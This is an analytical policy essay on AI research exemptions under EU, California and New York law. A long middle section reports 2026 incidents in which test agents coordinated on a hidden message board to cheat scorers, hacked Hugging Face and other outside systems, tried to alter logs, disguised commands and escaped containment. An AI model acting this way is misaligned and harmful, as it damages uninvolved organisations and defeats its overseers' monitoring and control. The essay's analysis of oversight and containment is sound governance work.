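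He prefers an argument based on Recital 97. A model can't do much for a company by itself. To run experiments, for example, it needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to make changes. Once the developer adds these, the model is part of an AI system, and the company puts that system into service when staff in the EU start using it. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market, so the general-purpose duties apply.

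This argument fits the way companies use their models. It also avoids the odd result of the Act covering a weak single-purpose system that a company uses in-house but not the company's most capable model. However, it relies heavily on Recital 97. Pistillo rejected the generous reading of Recital 109 because recitals can't override articles, and a company's lawyers could make the same objection here. He cites a ruling that a recital may help to interpret a rule, but a court would still have to decide whether Recital 97 clarifies the definition of placing on the market or extends it.

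In a sentence that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, Recital 97 also lifts the model duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company might argue that help with research is such a process. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the strongest in-house models probably belong in that group.

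The Act also applies only if there is some link to the EU, such as a developer's staff using the system in Dublin. If everyone who uses the system is in California, Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply when the company shares the system's output with colleagues in the EU who then use that output.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

If the Act does cover in-house models, a company could still claim the exemption in Article 2(6) by arguing that its model does only scientific research. The Act doesn't define "scientific research", so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also treats scientific research more leniently than research for products.

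REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions. Under official guidance, conditions are controlled if the researchers have measures to limit people's exposure to the substance and its release into the environment. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or looking for new uses for a substance. The distinction between the two therefore depends on scale as well as purpose.

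Pistillo applies both criteria to AI, and his examples of scientific research include interpretability, which tries to work out how a model does its computations. In one project, OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. A new training method that fixes weaknesses in current products would be product-oriented in Pistillo's view, as would a way to use the same chips more efficiently. If he is right, most of what a company would want an in-house model to do falls outside the exemption.

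The analogy works less well for scale. REACH can use weight because a larger quantity of a chemical can usually harm more people, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but DeepSeek's models show that it can be badly misleading. Pistillo also points out that some pure science is done on a very large scale. The team that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors.

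Purpose can be unclear too, since a discovery that began as pure science may end up in a company's product. The requirement of controlled conditions is probably the most useful part of the analogy, because a regulator can ask who has access to a model and which computers it can reach, whatever the model's size or purpose.

Under other readings, more company research would qualify as scientific. The legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose 2025 article Pistillo cites, compared the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A recital of the GDPR says scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and doesn't mention scale. If the AI Act uses the term in the same way, a company's work on new training methods could be scientific. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would accept the work of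 a corporate unit such as Google Health as scientific under certain circumstances.

The comparison with the GDPR is limited, however, because the GDPR relaxes only some of its rules for research, while Article 2(6) exempts a model from the AI Act altogether. That is a reason to interpret Article 2(6) more narrowly. A broad definition of "scientific" also wouldn't change the requirement that research be the model's sole purpose. Pistillo's narrow reading of the exemption therefore seems better. A company would have a stronger case arguing that the Act never covered its in-house model.

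### Four examples

A university might train a language model to deceive its users under certain conditions, then test whether safety training removes the behaviour. Researchers have run experiments like this with models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. If the university keeps the model on its own computers and uses it for nothing else, Article 2(6) exempts the model under both the narrow and the broad reading. Applying Article 55 would make little sense anyway, because a duty to reduce the model's risks would conflict with the experiment's purpose.

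A university with an exempt research model would keep the exemption even if the model were as capable as the best commercial ones. Under Recital 25, researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the Act would not give the AI Office power to check how well the university protected the model's weights.

If the university then publishes the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, it is less clear whether the exemption applies. Wernick and Meding argue that publication may count as placing the model on the market, since this can be done free of charge, and that Article 2(6) covers only putting a model into service. They suggest that uploading a model may not be part of research, if research means systematic investigation. That view seems too narrow, because other scientists often can't check a result without the model, and major conferences encourage authors to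 publish theirs.

The university's better defence is that the Act requires a "commercial activity". EU guidance on product rules takes into account how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and it excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Non-profits can still engage in commercial activity, but a university that uploads one model alongside a paper is in a much stronger position than one that regularly releases improved versions for businesses to build on.

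Even if publication brings the university under the Act, its duties may be modest. Most academic models are too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose. If one does count but poses no systemic risk, a suitable open-source licence would exempt the university from providing the technical documentation. This exemption does not cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk, so a university that published one could have the same duties as a large company.

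Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. They also suggest terms of use that allow only research. They concede that these precautions don't work well for general-purpose models, and that disclaimers wouldn't help if a model posed obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The hardest case is a company that never sells a model but uses it to design experiments and write code for its next commercial one. The company uses the model only for research, but that research is product-oriented, so Article 2(6) probably doesn't exempt the model. Article 2(8) exempts the development of the next model until the company releases it or puts it into service, but doesn't exempt the existing model, which the company has already put to work.

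The company's best argument is Article 3(63), which seems to describe exactly the kind of model it has, one used for research and development that nobody has placed on the market. Pistillo would answer that the company did place the model on the market, in the sense of Recital 97, by building it into a system for its researchers. The Act probably covers the model if staff in the EU use it, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

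The company could also claim that it is still testing the model. Anthropic described giving early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to a growing number of its staff for "provisional internal use and evaluation". Trying out a model on a few tasks is clearly a test, but if hundreds of engineers depend on it every day, it is hard to see why Article 2(8) should still apply. The Act doesn't specify when testing becomes regular use.

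If university biologists use a commercial chatbot to analyse their data, the developer keeps all its duties under the Act because it built the model to sell. The biologists don't take on those duties just by using the chatbot.

The biologists might also build the chatbot's underlying model into an agent that plans experiments. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to "systems or models", which may mean that a system built only for research can be exempt even if the model inside it isn't. That would be sensible, because the biologists could experiment freely with their agent while the developer remained responsible for the model, which it also sells to other customers.

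### The case for exempting research and the risk of avoidance

Freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, and scientists would have less of it if they had to satisfy a product regulator before trying out an idea. This is a strong argument for letting scientists investigate freely, but a weaker one for letting them publish a dangerous model or give it access to other people's computers. Biologists also have academic freedom, but they must still follow safety rules when they work with dangerous pathogens.

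Research models also usually reach fewer people. A hiring system that ranks made-up applicants can't deny anyone a job, and a deceptive model on an isolated computer can mislead only researchers who expect it to. This argument holds only if the model stays isolated, however, and in 2026 several unreleased models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. An in-house agent with few users could also affect everyone who later uses a successor it helped to build.

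The other main reason for the exemption, according to Wernick and Meding, is that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to comply with rules written for companies such as Google and Meta. The draft Code of Practice they examined in 2025 had about 50 pages of requirements, which could be enough to end a doctoral student's project on a small model. The argument doesn't apply to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and already employs people to test its models.

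The main criticism of the exemption is that it encourages companies to avoid the Act's rules. In 2023, before the EU adopted the final Act, Liane Colonna asked in the title of a book chapter whether the exemption is "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage". A company might describe commercial work as science, delay a product launch while using the model internally, or have a university partner publish a model that the company then builds into a product.

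The final text prevents the crudest abuses of the exemption. A company can't keep the exemption for a model it sells, even if the original project was scientific, and the "sole purpose" requirement excludes most models with mixed uses. A company that sells a product based on a university's model must meet the Act's requirements for that product. A more realistic worry is that a company will delay a model's launch. If Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exempt in-house models, a company can use its most capable model for years without the duties in Article 55, and gain a large commercial advantage without ever selling it.

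Wernick and Meding also don't want companies to use a generous research exemption to escape their duties. They would let researchers publish freely but label the results "pre-compliant research publications", with safeguards to stop commercial developers from using the same route. The label would warn honest users but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a dangerous model.

The exemption would be better if it depended on controlled conditions, as REACH's does. A laboratory that claimed the exemption would have to restrict access to the model and isolate it from outside computers, with stricter precautions for more capable models. A university with a small deceptive model could do this cheaply. A company could meet these conditions for a genuine experiment, but not while hundreds of employees used the model for everyday work.

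### The dispute over testing and the missing guidance

Companies and researchers have little official guidance on where the exemptions end. Interoperable Europe's *guidelines implementing ai act* describes the Commission's plan to publish guidance on many practical issues during 2026. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* mentions that stakeholders had asked for help with Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published even draft guidance on these exemptions.

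The first official answer may therefore come from an investigation. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raise the question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it doesn't. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He added that its drafters never foresaw models escaping from a test, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put such a model into service.

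An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This rule would be reasonable, but Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and makes no exception for tests that go wrong. Although the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, that limit doesn't clearly help the Commission either, because a developer whose model escapes wasn't trying to test it outside the laboratory.

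The Commission has a better argument if the company later sold the model. Some of the upper tier's requirements, such as notifying the Commission and assessing systemic risk, begin before release. Those requirements would have little effect if Article 2(8) exempted everything before release. The argument is much weaker if the company never released the model, unless a court accepts Pistillo's reading of Recital 97.

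In its first requests to providers of the most advanced models, the AI Office asked whether they test their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission fines either company on that basis, the Court of Justice may have to decide how far the research exemptions go.

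## The 2026 security incidents during testing and development

On several occasions in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Much of the case for exempting research depends on the assumption that a model kept for research can't harm anyone outside the laboratory because it has no customers, and these incidents contradicted it. The companies have reported no deaths or injuries, which matters a great deal for whether the law required them to report the incidents.

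### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent a program to attack and a secret string to retrieve as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks to see the most the models could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

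The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scorer. The version OpenAI used didn't make the check they were worried about, so the break-in gained them nothing.

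The agents did limited harm to Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update that the agents also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was close to release or just past it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI was offering Sol only as a preview to trusted partners. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布技术报告* (鲍), dates Sol's commercial release to July and notes that the agents ran a differently configured version without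 the usual safeguards.

The trouble had begun in training, when agents left their first messages for one another in May. Later that month, some agents reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this at the time, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

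METR and its partner, Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, so their account of the agents' behaviour is fairly reliable. They did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own statements about both.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The search missed a fourth, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The same outside firm had built all four test environments, and a mistake had left them connected to the internet. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

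| Claude model | Was it unreleased? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Yes | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Unclear | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and took user data |
| Mythos 5 | Unclear | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
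| Internal research model | Yes | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic runs tests of this kind before it releases a model, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may also have been unreleased at the time. Anthropic later counted both among its production models.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it retracted that description in its September assessment. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking. It stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable. The internal research model had stopped on its own, but it continued in most replays, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

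The assessment also includes Anthropic's estimate that the cyber safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests ran without such safeguards, as tests of maximum ability must. Once the isolation failed, a model under test was therefore more dangerous to outsiders than the same model would have been in a paying customer's hands, contrary to the common assumption that release increases the risk.

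Other organisations had similar problems. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given it internet access on purpose.

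### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September another of OpenAI's unreleased research models gained limited internet access, this time during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed.

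Four days before the escape, OpenAI had disclosed six other safety incidents and a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents also involved unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*), and the misbehaviour included misusing credentials and moving files online.

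The September escape is much weaker evidence of harm to outsiders than the July break-in. It is worrying because a model in training got out after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls. The company now runs frontier training with no live internet access, and it says a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A law whose duties start at release would give a company a reason to delay a model in this way, but it would have no bearing on the decision to pause.

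### What California's SB 53 required

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force. It requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summaries are confidential, and under the text on CounselStack, the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

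This duty could have mattered in May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, because a developer that took it seriously would have asked what else those agents could do. But the law concerns only catastrophic risk, and someone could have concluded in good faith that agents swapping hints about a test posed none. The law also doesn't define internal use. The phrase clearly covers engineers who write code with an unreleased model, but a company could argue that it doesn't cover a training run or a test.

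The duty to report critical safety incidents is even narrower. "Loss of control" fairly describes most of the 2026 events, but under the definition in the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining rule covers models that deceive their developers. It apparently doesn't apply to Anthropic's models, because they hid nothing. The little public information about the September escape suggests a gap in OpenAI's filters rather than deception by the model.

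The Hugging Face agents come closest. They tried to alter logs, and in over 7% of the transcripts they disguised one command as another. The rule's exception for tests that provoke deception shouldn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. However, Greenblatt reports that the disguised commands were crude trials and that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to mislead people. Their main target was an automatic scorer. The rule also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the incident showed one is a matter of judgement, though OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

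SB 53 may not have covered the research model at all. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI describes the research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was below the threshold, and if Sol is too, the research model may also have been. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on such thresholds, but OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework whenever it likes.

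If OpenAI did have to report the incident, it had 15 days from discovering it. Outsiders can't check whether it reported, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law. The state's emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. CalMatters (2025) notes that members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported this one to the state. The public learned of all these events from company announcements that SB 53 did not clearly require.

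### Brussels, Sacramento and Washington respond

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the European Commission's new enforcement powers began only days after the first disclosure. One complaint was that Brussels had learned of the break-in from a company blog. That complaint is fair, but the fault may lie with the Act rather than with OpenAI. Developers in the upper tier must report serious incidents, but if the exemptions for research and testing cover the internal model, OpenAI had no duty to report its actions. This defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it went on sale the same month and the incident revealed something about its risks that a regulator would want to know.

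In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under a law requiring reports of near misses, the Commission would have had most of these basic facts by August.

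California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit will be an early test of how much a state can do about a research model without relying on a special reporting duty. Even if SB 53 applied, its fines would be minor for OpenAI.

In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to 鲍. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, which SB 53 dropped. Dropping it looks like a mistake now that a switch of this kind has reportedly failed, in September.

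### Duties that begin before release

A duty that began at release would never have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. This is the clearest reason to start duties before release, and it doesn't depend on forecasts about future models.

Another reason is that developers make some of the important decisions during training. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible to do legitimately. It chose the other version because staff found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour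 worse. A check just before release might not have caught the problem, because Anthropic's own pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe.

Internal use needs attention for the same reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model built for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring a model while employees use it, as well as testing it beforehand.

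OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, holds that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers. OpenAI has obvious reasons to look cooperative while a regulator is questioning it. But it also knows more than anyone else about what went wrong, and it is asking for rules that would slow its own research.

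### Is this just computer security?

Many security specialists would describe these events as failures of basic security. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos takes this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He sees the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. If he is right, a new set of duties for AI models is unnecessary, because companies are already liable for damage that their carelessness causes, whether through an AI agent or an unpatched server.

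Anthropic's incidents partly support him, since the company believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. The Hugging Face case supports him less, because OpenAI had restricted internet access and the agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws. Network restrictions that are enough for ordinary software may fail against a program that spends days looking for a way through.

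Ordinary law also has gaps. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, and nobody at either company meant to hack anyone. Victims can sue for negligence, but only if they know something happened. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing until the company told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. A less candid developer could have kept quiet, and the victims might never have found out.

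McKerchar's argument is better as a guide to what the duties should contain. If containment decides the outcome, the law should require isolated environments, a check that the isolation works, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run. These are familiar security rules, and they don't require anyone to forecast what a model might do in society, which is the hard part of the EU's upper tier.

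### The risk of discouraging tests and disclosure

Stricter duties could make matters worse if they punished the companies that search hardest for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search, and after the fourth it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It urged other laboratories to do the same. California has sued OpenAI, which had published a long technical report on its failure, and a general counsel who saw this might advise against searching. Testing is also at risk. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and while such tests are stopped, nobody learns from them what a new model can do.

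This is a serious objection to strict liability for whatever happens in a test, but a poor one to a duty to report. Without such a duty, a company that discloses an incident takes the bad publicity while a rival that stays quiet avoids it, so the present arrangement already penalises disclosure. A law could fine developers for hiding an escape or skipping basic isolation, and treat leniently those that report promptly and fix the problem. SB 53's confidential channel is a sensible start, but too few incidents qualify for it.

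METR has proposed a modest version of this. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log agent misbehavior and have the root causes of the most serious cases investigated, preferably by independent researchers. The burden looks manageable, because both companies have already agreed to something similar. Anthropic gave METR broad access for an initial eight weeks, including access to staff, who may share confidential information.

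### What follows for small academic models

None of these incidents involved a university's model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model near the frontier, and the ones that drove the attack used an enormous amount of computing power on reasoning. A small language model that a doctoral student trains to study grammar couldn't carry out such an attack, even with an internet connection, so the Hugging Face incident doesn't justify taking away that student's exemption.

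However, size gives less protection than it may seem to. Anthropic's models got into the organisations in its July report with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its own agents soon. A university group could then download a capable model, remove its safeguards for an experiment and accidentally connect it to the internet. A specialist contractor made that mistake in Anthropic's tests, and a busy academic laboratory is unlikely to be more careful.

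An exemption tied to controlled conditions would handle both cases. The university group would have to isolate its model, while the student would have nothing dangerous to contain. The incidents offer little guidance on biological models, where the danger comes from what a person does with the output, which even perfect isolation would not prevent.

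## Whether research exemptions favour large companies

Requiring controlled conditions would put little burden on most universities, because few of them could train a model dangerous enough to need much containment. Large companies can train such models, so some critics suspect that research exemptions mainly benefit them. Other critics think the duties favour large companies, because small developers can't pay for the lawyers and safety tests. These complaints call for opposite remedies. Narrowing the exemptions would make matters worse if the duties are keeping small developers out, and lightening the duties would further help the largest companies if they already gain the most from exemptions.

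### Exemptions by institution, size and purpose

New York's amended RAISE Act, contained in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" regarding AI models. A university that trained a model to study deception would be exempt however large the model was, but would probably lose the exemption if it began to sell access. The wording may not protect a biology department that trains a frontier model to study disease, because its research would be about disease rather than AI models.

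A university's duties can also depend on its location. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. If researchers at MIT trained one on computers in Buffalo, they could have duties that researchers at Columbia wouldn't have for the same work. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), exempted academic research at accredited universities without requiring them to be in the state.

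The amended act also exempts Empire AI, a computing project that New York's universities share. The exemption names two bodies, which the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines as a research institute at the University at Buffalo and the non-profit corporation that builds and manages it. The exemption isn't limited to academic research, so, read literally, it would still apply if the corporation trained a frontier model and licensed it to businesses. The state didn't create Empire AI for that purpose, but legislators could easily have added that limit.

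The amendments also removed a useful safeguard. Under the 2025 version, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model would have taken on the developer's duties. The amended act defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. A company could therefore pay a university to train one as research, then buy it, and might have no duties itself. The sale probably wouldn't count as academic research, but by then the university would have no control over the model.

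AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) notes that California has no academic exemption. Under SB 53, the heavier duties depend on a $500 million revenue test. Oddly, this means Stanford would have the same duties as OpenAI if it trained a frontier model, because it takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants, health care and other sources. A start-up with wealthy investors but few customers would have much lighter duties.

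The EU exempts research based on its purpose and stage, regardless of who does it. Article 2(6) exempts models used only for scientific research, and other provisions exempt development before release. The table shows how the three laws would apply to someone who trains a model large enough to fall under their strictest rules.

| Who trains the model | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
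| Private university, only for AI research | Exempt if accredited and in the state | Covered | Exempt |
| Independent non-profit laboratory, only for AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Small company, before release | Light duties | Light duties | Mostly exempt |
| Large company, for its own product research | Covered | Covered | Disputed |

Only the EU's approach could exempt a large company's most capable in-house model. New York and California both require a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, although the framework can be weak. New York's exemption instead favours established universities over independent laboratories such as the Flatiron Institute, which belongs to the Empire AI consortium but isn't a university.

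### The computing gap

A university can benefit from New York's exemption only if it can train a model that the act would otherwise cover. The state's universities are better placed than most to do so because they share Empire AI Beta, a $40 million machine that came fully online in August 2026. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026) calls it the country's most powerful academic research computer. It has 288 Nvidia B200 chips, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*.

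If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second during training, about three times the speed of the older chips that DeepSeek used for V3, the whole machine would need about 11 years to reach the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody else could use it during that time, and more than 300 projects were already waiting for it in August, roughly one for every chip. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total, over 1,700 times as many as the machine has.

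The same machine could train a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute in a little over four months. Universities could therefore produce a capable model if they had the data and staff and were willing to devote most of a shared computer to it. But New York's law wouldn't cover that model. The exemption currently has almost no practical effect for universities or for companies that might hope to exploit it.

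The EU's exemption matters more to academics because universities can train models large enough to reach the Act's lower tier, which starts at about 10^23 FLOP. Empire AI Beta could do that much computation in four days. The exemption spares universities the paperwork if they meet its terms. Anyone who proposes abolishing it because large companies might abuse it would first have to address the effect on these researchers.

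Empire AI is evidence that computing costs exclude universities. The consortium explains in *Who We Are* that its members pooled their resources to get computing on a scale that individual universities couldn't readily build. It has more than $500 million in public and private backing, which is a great deal for academic research. But if a company spends $100 million on computing for one frontier model, Empire AI's backing would pay for about five such training runs, with nothing left for buildings, staff or the hundreds of projects in medicine and climate science.

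### What the duties cost small developers

Opponents of the 2025 RAISE Act warned that it would be too expensive. A letter from a group of them, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, predicted "unworkable burdens on technology developers". There are few reliable estimates of what frontier duties cost, so a worked example is useful.

Suppose a developer hires ten safety specialists at $400,000 a year each and spends another $1 million on outside tests and legal advice. The $5 million total is 5% of the $100 million in computing costs that SB 1047 paired with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and nearly as much as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. Computing has become cheaper since 2024, so compliance would probably be a larger share of a frontier model's cost now, but it would still be a small part of what the company spends on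 staff, experiments and serving customers.

A fixed set of duties is therefore hardest on developers of cheap models, but the compute and revenue tests in the state laws mostly exempt those developers. Even the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which had no revenue test, covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. None of these rules seems likely to stop a small start-up.

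The complaint is stronger in the EU, where the upper tier starts at 10^25 FLOP whatever the developer's revenue. At the same 2024 prices, a model just over that threshold would need about $10 million of computing, so $5 million of compliance would add 50% to the cost. A young company might reasonably keep its model just below the threshold. This is a better argument for making compliance cheaper, through shared tests or public help for small developers, than for exempting a model that may be dangerous.

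### The regulatory capture argument

Some opponents go further and suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. They think the largest AI companies welcome costly safety rules because smaller rivals can't comply with them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and both would benefit if their competitors struggled.

The fight over New York's 2025 bill doesn't fit this account well. WRVO (2025) reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill and wanted rules for specific uses, such as health care decisions. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes a lobbying group's Facebook ads, which cost at least $57,000 and were shown around 2 million times. Some of the ads presented the bill as bad for start-ups, which made a sympathetic example, but few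 start-ups had spent $100 million on training.

The bill's opponents also included a group with university members, even though the bill exempted university research. According to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, the AI Alliance, whose members included New York University and Cornell, ran ads claiming that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth". The group had opposed SB 1047 the year before. Membership doesn't prove that a university approved the ads, but academics could plausibly worry about a law that doesn't regulate them. Many of them study companies' open models, as Li pointed out in California, and an exemption for universities that develop models doesn't encourage Meta or IBM to release any.

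Companies can also capture regulation by weakening the rules, and the evidence for this is better. The final RAISE Act is much milder than the 2025 version, and according to its findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what those companies already do adds little to their work. A newcomer that passes $500 million in revenue has to write a framework from scratch, but it can afford to. The large companies gained more from weak rules than from any burden on their rivals.

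### What companies gain from models they keep

An unreleased model can be valuable to its developer even if no customer ever uses it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

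The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs a finished model for users. Researchers therefore still have to do or repair much of the work themselves, and a doubled success rate doesn't mean that OpenAI does research twice as fast.

A university can't afford to copy this. Fortune (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. At that rate, the price of Empire AI Beta would cover 67 researchers for a year. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower, because it doesn't pay its own list prices, but a university would have to pay them.

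Mink argues in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that frontier laboratories have a double advantage. They get powerful models early enough to work out how to use them, and they can afford to use them on a large scale. OpenAI's agents were logging 3.1 workdays of running time for every human workday. Mink acknowledges that the size of the advantage is hard to measure, and running time is a poor guide because an agent can spend hours on a task and fail.

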